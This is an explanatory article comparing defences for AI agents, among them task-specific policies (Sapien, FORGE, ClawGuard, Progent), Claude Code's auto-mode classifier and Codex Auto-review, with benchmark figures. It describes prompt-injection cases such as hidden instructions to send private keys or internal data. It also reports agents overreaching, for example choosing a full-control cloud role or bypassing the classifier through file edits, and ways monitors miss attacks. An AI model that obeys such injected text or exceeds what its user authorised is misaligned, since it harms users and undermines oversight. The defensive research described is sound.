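Most of the lost tasks failed because the policy writer guessed wrong about data it couldn't see. One policy used the hotel name from the request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

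Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. It spent an average of 148 seconds writing the policy for a Toolathlon task, while the fixed checks took under a millisecond per step. It made up part of this time because the policy also guides the agent. On tasks completed both with and without Sapien, the agent needed about 20% fewer steps with it. AgentDojo tasks took 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12–62 seconds without a policy. An extra minute is hard to justify when the task is to look up an appointment, but it matters less for a ten-minute job that runs unattended.

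These results provide little evidence about coding agents, because the researchers switched off Toolathlon's tool for running Python and required Sapien's policies to restrict any shell commands.

### Tool filtering: a list chosen from the request

The per-task tool list in that comparison closely resembles tool filtering, a defence that comes with AgentDojo. A model reads the user's request and picks the tools it needs, and the harness removes the rest before the agent starts. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared it with two stricter policies, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and five rounds of the same 97 tasks and 949 attacks:

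| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Tool filtering | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Check on the origin of arguments | 57.3% | 49.4% | 1.7% |
| Block on actions after reading untrusted text | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Tool filtering does very well for such a simple measure. It stopped five of every six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent finished more of its tasks under attack with filtering than without it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses AgentDojo's own published runs for comparison, which show a similar attack success rate of 6.5% and no drop in ordinary tasks completed.

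However, AgentDojo suits this defence because many of its attacks require a tool that the user's task doesn't. Like other tool lists, the filter can't stop the agent from misusing a tool that the task needs.

### Checking where an argument came from

Palumbo and colleagues' stronger policy addresses that weakness. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. When an agent that has read untrusted text tries to send something, the policy looks up the origin of the destination. Let *K* be the set of values that appear in the user's request, in records the operator maintains or in another trusted source. If a tool takes a destination, a call *a* passes this check when

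dest(*a*) ≠ ∅ and dest(*a*) ⊆ *K*

The first condition is needed because a call with no destination would otherwise pass automatically.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to `lee@example.com`. The document contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to another address. The agent needs the email tool, so tool filtering would permit both emails. FORGE permits the email to Lee, because that address is in the request, and refuses the other, because its address appears only in the document.

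The strictest policy in the table blocks both. It prevents the agent from taking any action with consequences once untrusted text enters its context, so the agent completed fewer than a third of its ordinary tasks.

For some actions, the destination must be trusted and the user must also have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion, on that target. If the user asks to delete the largest file without naming it, FORGE finds the largest in the file listing and checks that the agent chose the same one. After that file is deleted, a hijacked agent could read the listing again and delete the file that is now the largest. To prevent this, Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that refuses a target if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

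An operator can write this policy once, by hand, and it still adapts to each task because its rules refer to the user's request. This avoids relying on a model to write a correct policy. Palumbo and colleagues fixed their policies in advance for this reason, and they regard reliably generating task-specific policies as an unsolved problem.

The origin check reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.0% to 57.3%. Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results raised completion to 62.5% and cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but tool filtering with the same repetition completed 73.4% of tasks, with 3.1% of attacks succeeding. The origin check is worth using where one stolen payment would do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

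A value can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong. In a few runs, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates matched the request, but the policy didn't check the user's price limit. In tests of *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, attackers similarly diverted payments to already known payees.

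### ClawGuard's queue for doubtful actions

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also derives its rules from the request before any tool runs, but consults the user more. A model lists permitted and forbidden domains, file paths, tools and commands, and the user can edit the list before confirming it. The harness refuses a call if any part of it is forbidden and runs it if every part is permitted. Any other call waits in a queue for the user, and the harness refuses it if nobody answers in time. The operator's bans override the task's rules.

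In Zhao and colleagues' illustration, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The task's rules permit access to the blog's address and that folder, and the use of tools to fetch, read and write. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private key to a stranger's server. The harness blocks the attempt both because the task's rules forbid shell commands and because the operator's rules protect the folder containing the key. The agent then saves the summary without needing any approval.

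Across five models, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks prevented from 56.7% to 86.7% when attackers hid instructions in skills, which are files that extend what an agent can do. The agents kept 87.4% of their normal task completion if the harness rejected everything in the queue, and 95.1% if a user could approve up to three actions per task. But in the security tests, the harness rejected everything in the queue, so the results don't show how many attacks would succeed if a hurried user approved some of those actions.

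Attacks that changed only the agent's judgment got through, as they did with Sapien. For example, one skill contained instructions to play down safety risks in an evaluation.

### Mistakes in the written policy

All these systems apply a policy exactly, including any mistakes in it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how often a model makes such mistakes when it writes access rules in one pass. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that should have applied only to an item's owner. Another typical error was giving every nurse a permission meant only for the assigned nurse. The model also got the ban wrong in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something. Syntax checks don't detect these errors because the code is valid.

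Sapien denies by default, so the faulty bans would do little harm there, but the missing conditions would matter as much as in any other system.

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their policy writer can make policies too loose or too strict, but they consider today's models relatively accurate and expect newer ones to do better. Of the attacks that remained possible, unnecessarily loose policies accounted for 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. The policy often named a folder when it could have named a single file. These figures exclude looseness that none of the chosen attacks could exploit.

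Overly strict policies are safer than overly loose ones, but they can make an agent much less useful. *ActGov* (2026) refines its policies on sample tasks and attacks. In its tests, policies from every model kept attack success below 0.7%. Even with the model that wrote the best policies, the agent completed only 53% of tasks when nobody was attacking it, and some other models wrote still more restrictive policies.

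Testing a policy before use does not guarantee that it will work on new tasks. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's customer-service rules into FORGE's policy language five times, and revised each version until it agreed with a model acting as judge on every recorded decision. They then ran each version 15 times on new tasks. Two versions succeeded every time, as the hand-written policy did, but the worst succeeded only 10 times.

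The main fault was a rule that required an accepted reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only for claims under travel insurance. The fault hadn't shown up in the recordings because they contained only three cancellations, all of which broke the airline's rules. A policy that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions on all three. A useful set of test cases therefore needs to include both actions the policy should permit and actions it should refuse.

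### Tasks that change midway

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca handles tasks poorly when they depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the policy writer lacks information about what that will involve.

Sapien lets a policy contain a gap for the model to fill in later. For the request to do the tasks on a to-do list at a given address, the initial policy is one line:

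`get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)`

The agent may fetch that page and nothing else. Sapien then gives the page's text to the policy writer, which writes a policy for the tasks listed there. If the tasks are to forward an invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary, the new policy permits one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

This exposes the policy writer to outside text, which the design otherwise avoids. Tiffany and colleagues answer that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, so the page counts as part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list could add a harmful task. The argument is convincing for a private to-do list, but less so for a shared page where strangers can post. In their security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker who controls the page can get any call permitted.

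*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) allows the policy to change at any point. After a tool returns a result, a model may propose a new policy *P*′ to replace the current policy *P*. A solver, a program that compares the two sets of rules logically, then checks whether *P*′ ⊆ *P*. If so, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Other changes need approval, but these made up only 6% of updates.

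In the main AgentDojo test, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system approved every proposal to widen a policy. The low rate must therefore have come mostly from how well the model identified what each task needed. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every proposal to widen it, no attack succeeded.

Progent would handle the earlier example, in which issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, better than Sapien. Sapien's writer might not leave a gap in the policy, because there is no sign in the request to summarise the issue that one is needed. Progent could propose access to the second issue when the agent discovers it, and ask the user.

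Individually permitted steps can also combine to cause harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Conseca, whose policies check one action at a time. Sapien's policies can limit the order and number of calls, which addresses part of the problem, but a harmful sequence that fits the policy still runs.

### Vague requests

When a user says only "handle my inbox", almost any email action might be what they want, so Sapien writes a policy that permits nearly all of them. People who give an assistant short, trusting instructions therefore get the least protection. The benchmarks probably understate this problem, because a task with an automatic test of success has to be fairly specific.

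A request can also seem precise but be ambiguous. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues propose that a future version detect unclear requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes the policy. That would work for a broad request like "handle my inbox", but not for the reply to Bob, because the policy writer never sees the inbox and can't detect that there are two Bobs. The user would have to be asked which Bob they meant during the task, after the agent had already read the attacker's email.

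## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier in place of the user's approval

Sapien has a model write an allow-list for each task. Claude Code's users can write their own, and many have written lists that permit almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't specify whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad; otherwise, about half did.

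OpenAI has the same problem with its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of them let Codex run any command starting with `python` outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with protections off.

### Why a rule for an interpreter permits nearly everything

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. If a user adds the rule `Bash(python *)` so that the agent can run a script that draws charts, the rule also covers a script that deletes the user's photographs or uploads a customer list, and the agent can write either one.

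Most entries on an allow-list permit a limited set of actions. For example, `git status` and `ls` let an agent check the state of a repository and list its files. Adding `python` lets the agent do nearly everything the user's account can do, because a Python program can open files, use the network and start other programs. The rest of the list then hardly matters, and only the operating system's limits, such as the sandbox, restrict what a script does.

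People probably write such broad rules because narrower ones don't prevent many approval requests. An agent writes short scripts for many small jobs, so permission for one exact command rarely applies again. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the broad rules to users' frustration with being asked constantly.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reports that users who keep the prompts approve 97% of them; it reported 93% in March 2026. Sixty-two percent of users have skipped prompts by using bypass mode or choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

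A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because a careful user would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. This shows that they sometimes object, but a plan also gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, including matters of taste.

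Research on users suggests that some of these approvals are automatic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The problem existed before agents, as few phone users read or understood the permission screens that apps showed at installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that agents make the judgment harder because the information a person needs may lie outside the action.

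Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them have changed how they supervise.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts and give users little or no control over it. Auto mode, Anthropic's version of such a reviewer, appeared in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans that August.

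### The order of decisions

Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a fixed order, in which the first step that applies normally settles the matter:

1. **Explicit rules.** These are the same deny, ask and allow rules that Claude Code uses in Manual mode.
2. **Safe tools and project edits.** Claude can read and search files, and edit those in the project, without review. Edits to some protected files are an exception.
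3. **The classifier.** A separate model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Claude Code suspends some broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would otherwise let the most dangerous commands through at the first step, before the classifier could check them. These include rules that allow the whole shell, any use of an interpreter, or package managers' script-running commands, as well as rules that let Claude start helper agents freely. The suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

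Auto mode suspends the allow rules on a block-list, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete. A rule for an interpreter that nobody thought to list stays in force. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` also stay in force, and the commands they cover skip the classifier. Users can turn on `classifyAllShell` to suspend every shell allow rule in auto mode, but they then have to wait for the classifier to review commands that would otherwise have run at once.

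### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file for Claude, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes Claude's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. If text on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't see the page, but it can still judge that the user didn't ask for this.

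This protection also leaves the classifier with less context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested a version that also received Claude's messages and the tool results, but it was worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

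Codex's Auto-review, by contrast, uses a reviewer that reads tool results and the agent's visible messages and can look up missing facts itself, according to OpenAI. It could therefore find out where the job number came from, but it is also more exposed to text written by an attacker. Claude Code's harness has since begun to collect a few facts directly and pass them to the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any.

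The classifier applies rules written in plain English. Anthropic divides them into hard rules, such as the one against sending private data out, and soft rules, which the user or a listed exception can override. To override a soft rule, the user has to ask for the specific action. For example, Claude may force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo".

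These rules are mostly a block-list, applied by a model's judgment instead of string matching. The rules for destinations are closer to an allow-list, because the classifier treats only the project and its configured remote copies as trusted until the user names others.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish anything yet. The classifier has to find that message again at each check, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

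### Two stages, and what follows a refusal

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning, erring towards blocking. If the result is to block, it processes the same material again and reasons before making a final decision, which may be to allow the action. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower second one.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason, usually as the name of a rule, and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

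An unattended run has no user to prompt. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This makes a long job less likely to stop overnight for a trivial reason, but it also means a hijacked agent can keep trying.

If the classifier returns no usable result, Claude Code blocks the action. This is the right default for a safety check, and it is stricter than the default for hooks that call a web service.

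### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It reported percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 850 | about 3 | 18 |
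| Both stages | 40 | about 9 | 57 |

The slower stage keeps 810 ordinary actions from being blocked, but it also lets through about six more of the 52 overreaching ones. Without it, auto mode would block one action in twelve. If an agent made 10,000 calls and ten of them overreached, the two stages together would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless calls.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The default classifier has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and its rules have changed too.

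In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

An independent test of unclear consent produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. The agent took 253 state-changing actions in response, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized.

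Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often made the same change by editing a file. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control, but that doesn't help if the edited file controls something outside the project. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

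Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The results show how the classifier handles vague requests, but not how often users make them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

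| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped only six (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The testers therefore did worse where a second check would have been most useful, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming.

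The difference between testers and auto mode was larger in long sessions. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than developers are with their own work. They had no code, customers or passwords of their own to lose, and they worked in an environment someone else had set up. But they knew researchers were evaluating them, though not on what. The study also gives no figure for how many harmless commands were blocked, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

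*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how much the setting can matter. In this study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach. They saw plain-language descriptions, faced only 18 prompts, and had no task besides supervising.

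Another group used a model to handle some actions automatically and refer the rest to the user. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code avoids this by sending a refusal to the agent first, not to the user.

Yan also asked some participants to write standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent tried to act, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreach.

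Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and nobody graded the sessions that weren't flagged.

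### Attacks on Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. Both agents used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had written, so the test didn't include the protections in each company's own browser extension.

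| Agent and mode | Successful attacks, of 720 |
|---|---|
| Claude models in bypass mode | fewer than 1 on average (0.09%) |
| Claude models in auto mode | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access | 137 (19.03%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 42 (5.83%) |

These results are weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any permission check, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded with Full Access. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as measuring the underlying models.

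The researchers tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. They tested the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the results could differ with that version.

OpenAI's own evaluation was more favourable. Of the 720 Codex actions that needed review in its snapshot, Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that, on artificial tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% across all categories, mostly because the reviewer rated some of the actions too minor to block.

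OpenAI's overreach figure looks better than Claude Code's 83%, but it comes from artificial cases, while Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it rarely interrupts people, but users approve some requests without reading them, so the figure is weaker evidence that its decisions are correct.

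Artificial attacks are still useful for finding weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks that Apollo had withheld and the old version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

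### Fixed limits or a model's judgment

When auto mode appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by defences against prompt injection that depend on AI. He argued for a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically, so the same request always gets the same answer. He also noted that auto mode let agents install the packages a project declares, so it wouldn't protect a user if someone had tampered with one of them.

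Anthropic replies that few people review actions as carefully as the critics would like. Its August figures partly persuaded Willison (2026), who accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. However, he noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent tests. Later that month, Willison (2026) discussed an outside researcher's successful attack on auto mode and again recommended a sandbox.

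Much of the disagreement comes from comparing auto mode with different things:

| Auto mode compared with | Result | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Testers approving prompts | much better | developers pay no more attention to their own projects |
| Flagged sessions with manual approval | better | users of both modes do similar work |
| Correct answers to vague requests | poor | users often leave the limits of a task unclear |
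| Careful review of every action | probably worse | someone has the time and skill to do it |
| A strict sandbox | less predictable | the agent can do the job within fixed limits |

Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

Predictability matters most when an agent can try again. If a classifier misses a share *q* of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

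1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q* is 17% and attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier's input includes the earlier attempts and Claude usually changes course after a refusal. A sandbox that blocks all network access would block repeated attempts as reliably as the first.

But a deterministic rule can also be consistently wrong. `Bash(python *)`, for example, approves every matching command, whatever the code does. Sandboxes are better because they directly limit which files an agent can access and where it can connect, but their allow-lists can also be too broad. Anthropic learned from one of its own products that approving a domain permits everything that domain's services can do, including receiving stolen files.

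Fixed limits also can't detect whether an action matches the request. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A sandbox that let Claude manage cloud roles would probably have allowed either role.

A classifier won't catch a harmful action if an attacker has tricked the user into requesting it, because the action matches the request. Only a limit on what the agent can reach will stop it. For this reason, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. This is close to Willison's position, but the sandbox is a separate control, so a user can run auto mode without it.

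Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, but it makes sense to ban actions that are never acceptable and let a classifier judge those that depend on what the user asked for.

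### Running a command before approving it

Neither text rules nor a classifier that reads only text can determine what a script will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this with a command that clears out old build files. Each project's configuration defines what the command does, so it deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

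Their system, Caper, runs the command before it decides:

1. It saves a copy of the container where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records what happens.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the copy and tells the agent why.

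The command runs only once, so a script can't pass a trial run and then do something harmful in the real one. It could still set up something harmful to run later, and Caper instructs the model to check for that.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper against six other systems, including auto mode. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in eight with Caper and in 36 to 96 with the others. Caper wrongly blocked one of 102 matching tasks where the tool was harmless. The researchers built these tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, which favours Caper. But Caper also did best on 682 tasks adapted from another group's benchmark, where harm occurred in about 46, compared with at least 101 for the others. Auto mode ran with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its scores may not reflect how it performs with Claude.

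Caper cuts off the network because it can restore files but can't recall an email. It can still let a command download packages from approved sites, because the downloads stay in the container and disappear if Caper restores the copy. A command that has to change something outside the container, such as a customer database, still needs a decision before it runs.
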